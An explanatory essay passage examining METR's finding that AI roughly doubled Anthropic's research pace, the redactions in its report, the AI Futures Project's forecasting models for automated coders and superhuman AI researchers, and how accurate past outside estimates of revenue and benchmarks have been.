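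A single jump in training compute is harder to rule out from outside. Mythos Preview gained eight points over Opus 4.6 in two months, while the earlier trend predicted a gain of two to three. On the same rough assumptions, a training run about three times as large as the trend predicted would explain the rest. Anthropic had enough chips for such a run, and the public estimate of Mythos Preview's training compute was speculation.

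METR had Anthropic's internal compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If the scores rose faster while training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, the extra progress must have come from better methods, software or data.

Anthropic researchers gave METR different explanations for the acceleration. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

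The 80% can be read as AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors added 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet do major work by itself on the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers reported early signs that this might soon change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot properly examine that finding because Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks.

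Staff gave much higher estimates of their own speed-up. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress nearly four times as fast, which is above METR's range. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 10, which would make the poll fairly consistent with METR's conclusion. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, and it is too weak to show which conversion is right.

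### Anthropic's public and private August reports

Anthropic had already published its own view in its August 2026 Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the public version: Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged, and AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also received a private version.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's early measures of progress. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

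The public statement may have been true, because Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's main estimate compares the company's progress with its own past. On METR's central figures, progress is twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The public statement is still a poor summary of the private one. It leaves out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was, so a reader could wrongly take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a comfortable margin.

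The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

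In early November, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Later that month, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

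### What outsiders could have worked out

Published scores showed that Mythos Preview was a big jump. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, without access to Anthropic's unreleased models, one could reasonably argue that the jump was a single event and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump brings every later date forward by the same number of months, while a lasting increase in rate brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

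METR's graph added several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4". METR placed them by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts models that never reached customers on the same timeline as the others. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models. The newer internal models raised that estimate to 1.9.

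Some ambiguity remained. dprkay redrew the graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. That slope would be about 25 points a year instead of 29. This is still a clear acceleration, so METR's basic finding holds, but part of the year's gain would be a one-off.

Kwa's estimate from code output agrees fairly well with METR's. Under Greenblatt's formula, it implies that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast, and METR's central figures imply the same number for AI's contribution. The close match is partly coincidence, since Kwa used code from the second quarter and METR was describing October. If AI's share is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI contribution between about 1.2 and 2.1. The lower figure of 1.3, from Cotra's assumptions, also falls within that range.

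Other public figures are weaker confirmation than they seem. For example, the doubling time of METR's time horizons has roughly halved, but the older figure covers 2019 to 2025, and the ECI's faster trend began in 2024. Much of that acceleration therefore probably came before the period in which METR found Anthropic speeding up.

Revenue has a similar problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

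Some well-informed people had expected much less acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either, according to Mowshowitz. Because METR found more acceleration than its team expected, it is less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for.

Public evidence, much of it based on Anthropic's own statements, could therefore support a speed-up of roughly 1.3 to 1.7. METR needed inside access to see the scores of unreleased models, to rule out training compute as a cause, and to learn that Anthropic was privately less sure than its public report suggested. Access also let METR ask staff about causes, though their answers conflicted.

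### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing.

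Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Publishing everything would not have resolved this uncertainty, but it would have let outside experts argue about the interpretations. As it is, METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is believable for estimates of algorithmic progress, since a competitor could use them to see which methods are worth copying. It is also a safety argument, because a group worried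 about rapid progress would not want to help every developer speed up.

Sharing secrets with an evaluator has risks. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Critics accept that some secrecy was necessary but object to how much Anthropic withheld. Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, though he preferred a redacted report to none and praised the company for allowing the investigation. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could show legislators the full evidence without revealing it to competitors.

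Anthropic also had a large financial interest in how people saw its pace. METR published two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, and less than two months after its chief executive, Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Fast progress could attract investors and support his case for slowing down, but it could also invite regulation, so it is hard to say whether the company would have wanted a higher or lower estimate.

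The redactions could not have changed METR's conclusions, because METR had already seen the evidence. Anthropic's power to decline requests is a more serious weakness. A company can affect the conclusion by withholding an unfavourable record, and the evaluator may not know what it missed.

Such heavy redaction was unusual. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the danger of models undermining the company's work. In a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages withheld from the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

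A developer that can veto a report does not necessarily redact it. Anthropic had the right to block publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. That review was based only on the company's internal report. The November assessment examined how Anthropic develops its models in much more depth, which probably explains why the company had more information to keep from competitors.

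Anthropic has since widened access while keeping its control over publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR staff received equipment and space in the company's offices in October, but that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. A second group's own estimate from the same records would be a useful check on METR's judgement, even if neither group could publish the records.

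Until then, readers have to base their trust partly on METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic. METR notes that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be gentle. Even so, in May 2026 it criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

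Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR said that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported finding such a speedup at Anthropic.

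METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them. But it said the evidence in Anthropic's report alone would probably have led it to disagree. By the same standard, the published part of METR's November assessment gives good support for the claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but much weaker support for the claim that the pace has doubled. Readers have little besides METR's word for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

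## Combining the evidence into a forecast

A forecaster needs a theory of how chips, test scores and research speed are connected to turn measurements of them into a date. The AI Futures Project has expressed its theory as a computer model. It published three updates to its forecasts in 2026, and each moved the dates earlier, the last by far the most.

### How the model produces a date

The model starts with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer finds methods that reach the same capability with a fifth of the operations, its effective compute rises fivefold without any new chips. In the model, the ECI is a logarithmic scale of effective compute, so every tenfold rise adds a fixed number of points. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the frontier was at 161 points and growing by 15 points a year.

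The model's next input is the level of effective compute at which a company would have an Automated Coder, an AI it would rather keep than its human software engineers. Nobody can measure this level in advance, so the project infers it from other trends, which it calls anchors. If the level were equivalent to 191 points, the Automated Coder would be two years away at 15 points a year.

Growth won't stay at 15 points a year if AI speeds up research, so the model includes a feedback loop. Better AI does more of the research, software improves faster, and the next model arrives sooner. The full model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight, which makes the loop easier to follow, and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its central formula is:

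Research output = (human labour ÷ (1 − f))^α × computing^ζ

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and α and ζ determine how strongly output responds to labour and to computing power. AI does its share so quickly that people can spend all their time on the rest. If AI does half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and if it does 95%, they have 20 times as much. With α at 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, research output rises by a factor of 1.2 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

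The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Kwa assumed that computing was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, f would take 7 to 20 months to rise from 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on how easily better models translate into automated work. Kwa also assumed that software becomes harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas.

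In the AI Futures Project's model, AI can eventually do every coding task, whereas Kwa's f only approaches 100%. The project's model also has a second stage, after the Automated Coder, in which AI gets better at choosing what to research and speeds up progress further. Since August, it has included the time a developer needs to train a new AI model before benefiting from better methods.

### Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue

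Until August, the project used METR's time horizon as its anchor. Its main advantage is that METR measures it directly. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Largely as a result, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

It is hard to say what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of that horizon is easier than the last. Todd reports a common argument that an AI with the planning skills for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. One reader replied that junior programmers who can do a task of several weeks are often nowhere near ready to lead a project lasting years. Kwa found that changing only the parameter for how difficult successive doublings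 are could move the full model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Time horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that time horizons on software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources are about 20 times those on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, a factor of 20 equals almost 16 months of progress.

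In August the project switched its main anchor to coding uplift. It extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Uplift appeals to the project because it can say more confidently what uplift an Automated Coder implies, around 20 to 32. Uplift also concerns real work, which time horizons measure only indirectly.

The trend in uplift comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The comparison is loose because the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from another survey.

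Surveys like these probably overstate the gains, as METR (2026) warns. If staff always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still right, and the Automated Coder arrives only one doubling time later than forecast. The error is more serious if staff exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

A reader commenting on the August update raised a more basic problem. Uplift measures how much AI helps a programmer, but an Automated Coder has to work without one. In Kwa's formula, AI that makes labour 20 times as productive still leaves people 5% of the tasks, and if nobody did those, output would be zero. The full model avoids this by making the curve for automated coding level off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI eventually automates every task. Kwa calls that number somewhat arbitrary.

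Revenue, the third anchor, is harder to exaggerate because customers have to pay. The project estimates that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and extrapolates from this to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. But a company can also earn more by taking customers from a rival, increasing its margins or moving chips from research to serving customers. The project assumes that Anthropic's revenue growth will soon slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. If an Automated Coder corresponded to a hundred times today's revenue, tenfold annual growth would reach that level in two years, and sixfold growth in about two years and seven months.

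### An uplift extrapolation with numbers

The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three inputs:

Months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or a little over 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues show for this calculation. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

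| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Anthropic's staff reported a present uplift of 4 for Mythos Preview, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's experiment with programmers, is 1.04. The forecast dates based on these two values are more than two and a half years apart. Raising the uplift needed for the milestone from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so a better measurement of present uplift would help more than a better definition of the milestone.

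### Adding judgement to the model

Each forecaster ran the full model with their own inputs and weights for the three anchors, then adjusted the result. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
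| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and reduced its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be going about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

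Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors "independently" gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than independent results would, because he chose the inputs for all three anchors and they all depend on the same estimates of effective compute growth. According to the update, the forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but they may still have unconsciously picked ones that confirmed their existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for that anchor.

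### The November update

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI contribution of 1.7. One way to get that number is to split the doubling into two factors that multiply together:

2 = 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 = 1.74 × 1.15

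AI then makes progress 1.74 times as fast, and everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast. Adding the contributions instead of multiplying them gives 1.67 for AI, which also rounds to 1.7. The result depends more on METR's inputs than on the method. If AI accounted for half of the doubling, the AI factor would be 1.4.

The November update mainly forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's best human researchers. It uses six methods:

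| Method | Main input | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | METR's estimates | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software research uplift per ECI point | METR's estimates, with or without staff reports of uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Simple theoretical model | Assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
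| Growth in the share of research tasks automated | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in labour uplift | Staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates spread over about a year and a half, partly because the methods treat feedback differently. The full model lets each improvement speed up the next. The straight-line method for research taste, the automation graph and the labour uplift trend leave out this feedback, so they should give later dates if it is real. The methods also have different starting points. In the typical run that matched the 1.7, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is higher than the straight-line method usually assumes.

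The February date moves later if the runs must also match an AI contribution of 1.2 in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the runs that matched only the November figure were speeding up even faster.

All the forecasters in the update now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do practically all mental work, will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

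Keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate of 1.7 treats that estimate as certain, although METR was very unsure of it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI contribution that high by November. Suppose an assessment like METR's would produce an estimate of 1.7 half the time when the true figure is at least that high, and a tenth of the time when it is lower. Someone who started at 4% should then move to only about 17%, while someone who started at 20% should move to 56%.

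If the model was wrong and 4% was far too low, its February 2027 date also deserves less trust, because that date comes from the few runs that happened to fit. Part of the update is a search for the fault in the model, which reaches no firm conclusion.

### From one company's year to the whole industry

The evidence for the speed-up comes from Anthropic and may not apply to other developers. METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 when it included every developer's models. If 80% of that were due to AI, the AI contribution would be 1.3. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks with its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI-driven research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen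 further behind. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still trail.

This matters less than it seems for estimating when the first company will reach a milestone, since one fast developer is enough. It matters a good deal for estimating how many companies will get there, or how long the others will take to follow.

The trend also covers only a year and a small number of models, some of which are closely related. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph are versions of released ones, because they have the same dates as the released models and their scores differ by only about 1.7 points. That difference is three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, so these models add little independent evidence. dprkay's alternative reading is a one-off jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. On that reading, AI's contribution would be about 1.5 if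 its share was still 80%.

A trend can speed up once and then continue at a steady rate. In April, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures of capability. Three of the measures had accelerated, but two straight lines with different slopes predicted the data best. That pattern fits a single advance, such as reasoning models, better than it fits a feedback loop. Most of the year in which METR found Anthropic speeding up came after this analysis, so a feedback loop may have started since.

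The 80% share is the least checkable input to the November forecast, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

### Bottlenecks and the case for later dates

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to doubt that AI's help to researchers explained most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but not in the computing used for experiments. Greenblatt's model of research predicts that doubling experimental computing relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If METR's 1.7-fold speed-up included that effect, AI's help to researchers would account for only about a 1.4-fold speed-up.

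A company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive, so Tadepalli thinks this probably happened. AI would then arguably deserve some of the credit for the extra experiments too. But that part of the speed-up would eventually stop, because a company can't keep moving chips to experiments for ever.

The critics and supporters also disagree about how much AI could plausibly be helping. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote in April that a fourfold serial uplift was very unlikely. Seven months later, Cotra put the figure at around 10 and thought Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it by hiring any number of people.

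Tadepalli finds such figures unbelievable. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, matching a sevenfold serial uplift takes 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree.

When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep using the newest models. If the remaining 60% of the staff could match the full team by using those models, the models would be equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1.67. The square root of 1.67 gives an uplift of about 1.3. However, OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 measures only the improvement since GPT-5.2 and the total uplift must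 be higher. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be above 1.3, though far below 7.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two questions that the forecasts combine: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. Davidson, whose simple model is one of the six in the November update, thinks METR's report clearly points to an earlier date for full automation, but that the evidence on continued acceleration could still support either answer.

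Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little unless computing grew faster too. Davidson considers that view refuted, because progress roughly doubled while computing stayed on trend. But Tadepalli disputes that experimental computing stayed on trend, and METR's findings don't establish that it did. Davidson also allows that a shortage of computing could matter later, or that some improvements in method might work only on larger models. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

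Getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything may be slower than the AI Futures Project assumes. Developers can check the results of much AI research on a computer, but they may have to collect data from the outside world to train AI for other work. METR's evidence concerns only AI research, so by itself it gives little support to the 35% to 65% forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

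The sceptics' dates are still early by most people's standards. Kwa's model, which uses deliberately cautious assumptions and predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

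The evidence seems to support a substantial chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but a table of six similar dates might suggest too much confidence, because some of them share sources. The two earliest dates depend on METR's findings at Anthropic, and the two latest depend on Anthropic's automation graph and reports from its staff. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extended the same graph and also got near-full automation by the end of 2027. Since Todd and the AI Futures Project used the same data, Todd's result checks their arithmetic but isn't independent evidence.

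### Combining estimates that share a source

A reader can combine several forecasts by averaging them and adjusting the margin of error. Suppose one method predicts a milestone in 16 months and another in 20, each with a 90% margin of 10 months either way. The average is 18 months. If the methods' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the margin shrinks to 10 ÷ √2, or about 7 months. The combined range is then 11 to 25 months.

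Now suppose that both methods use the same staff survey. Errors in the survey contribute a margin of 8 months to each estimate, and errors peculiar to each method contribute 6. Margins combine by their squares, so each estimate still has a margin of 10 months, since 8² + 6² = 10². Averaging reduces only the part that differs:

Combined margin = √(8² + 6² ÷ 2) = √82 ≈ 9 months

The range is now 9 to 27 months, or 18 months plus or minus 9, which is hardly narrower than either method gave alone. Ten methods that all used the survey would still leave a margin of about 8 months either way, whereas ten independent methods would reduce it to about 3.

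## Testing how reliable outside estimates have been

Those margins of error were invented for the example. An analyst can measure real ones only when a developer discloses the true figure or a prediction's date passes. Both have happened often enough for analysts to compare how well outsiders estimate money, test scores and the pace of research. Training compute is harder to check because developers of closed models have almost never published it afterwards.

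### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's sale of shares provided the best test so far. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 revenue and costs from reports in The Information, a technology news site. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected other press figures in June, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gave a reported revenue rate in August.

The table compares these estimates with later figures. The 2025 figures come from a draft of the offering documents that Reuters reviewed, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The 2026 figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

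| Anthropic figure | Outside estimate | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion (February 2026) | $4.6 billion (September 2026) | 2% too low |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion (February 2026) | $7.33 billion (September 2026) | 7% too low |
| All operating costs, 2025 | $9.7 billion (February 2026) | $12.65 billion (September 2026) | 23% too low |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion (June 2026) | $4.7 billion (October 2026) | 2% too high |
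| Yearly revenue rate, end of July 2026 | $65 billion (August 2026) | $67 billion, average for the third quarter (October 2026) | Between 3% too low and 10% too high |

The last error is a range because the two figures cover different periods. Revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third. If it grew steadily, July's rate would have been about $59 billion.

Most of these estimates are close, but they were based on the company's own numbers. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its revenue as gross margin. Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion, went to running models for customers, and added this to the training cost to get $6.8 billion. The small error therefore mainly shows that the leaked numbers were genuine.

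The estimate of total costs was less accurate because it needed another step. Epoch AI added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue, but that projection excluded depreciation and possibly staff share awards. After subtracting computing costs, Epoch AI had $2.9 billion left for staff and everything else, when the true figure was about $5.3 billion. This was an error of 45%, compared with 23% for total costs.

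Epoch AI also suggested in February that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in annualised revenue by the middle of 2026. By August, press reports put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at just over $40 billion. The two companies count revenue differently, You and Bye warn. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. This accounting difference would have to make up more than a third of Anthropic's reported revenue to cancel its lead.

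This evidence supports one input to Epoch AI's estimate. Dina reports that spending on computing tripled in 2025, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, close to the $2.5 billion that Epoch AI took from the press. None of this confirms how many chips Anthropic uses, because the conversion from dollars to chips is still unchecked.

Estimates of training compute have had no comparable test. The method based on benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but this error was measured only on models whose compute was already known. Musk's disclosure about Grok 4 covered its parameter count, which Li had underestimated by about a third, but not its training compute.

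### Predictions for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 2025 results with the median answers of 421 people who took a survey at the start of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assess the scenario they published in April 2025.

| Prediction | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 3% too low |
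| Survey: SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Survey: Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Survey: OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point too low |
| Survey: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
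| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 10% too low |
| *AI 2027*: first company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |

Forecasters did better on benchmarks than on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue rate as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Correcting this would have raised the median forecast to about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold rather than the 3.4-fold implied by the median forecast.

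These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the survey's organisers online, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Accurate benchmark forecasts over one year are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right.

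Other scorecards are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Because the predictions had no probabilities, the 48% success rate could reflect poor judgement or bold predictions. A forum post, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades the 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-weight models would fade, but they have stayed within months of the leaders.

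### Forecasts of the pace of research

A whole scenario is harder to grade than a single number. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They raised the 65% figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

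For time horizons, *AI 2027*'s grade depends on which version of its forecast one uses. The real trend was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The two figures differ because the published graph was drawn incorrectly.

In February, AI's contribution to research speed was among the quantities lagging behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead, based on their estimate of a 1.7-fold contribution at Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had put the probability of that figure below 4%.

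Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the model was bad. The 1.7 is also an estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, and the miss would be much smaller. But the forecasters treated the miss as a serious failure and began looking for the cause.

The project's dates for AGI have also been unstable. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's median as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. One reason for the move to 2033 was METR's experiment in which AI slowed programmers down, a result that is now out of date. A year after giving 2035, Lifland and his colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

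*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt's review of his own expectations, allows a more exact test. He had thought it plausible that a model would reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He therefore cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

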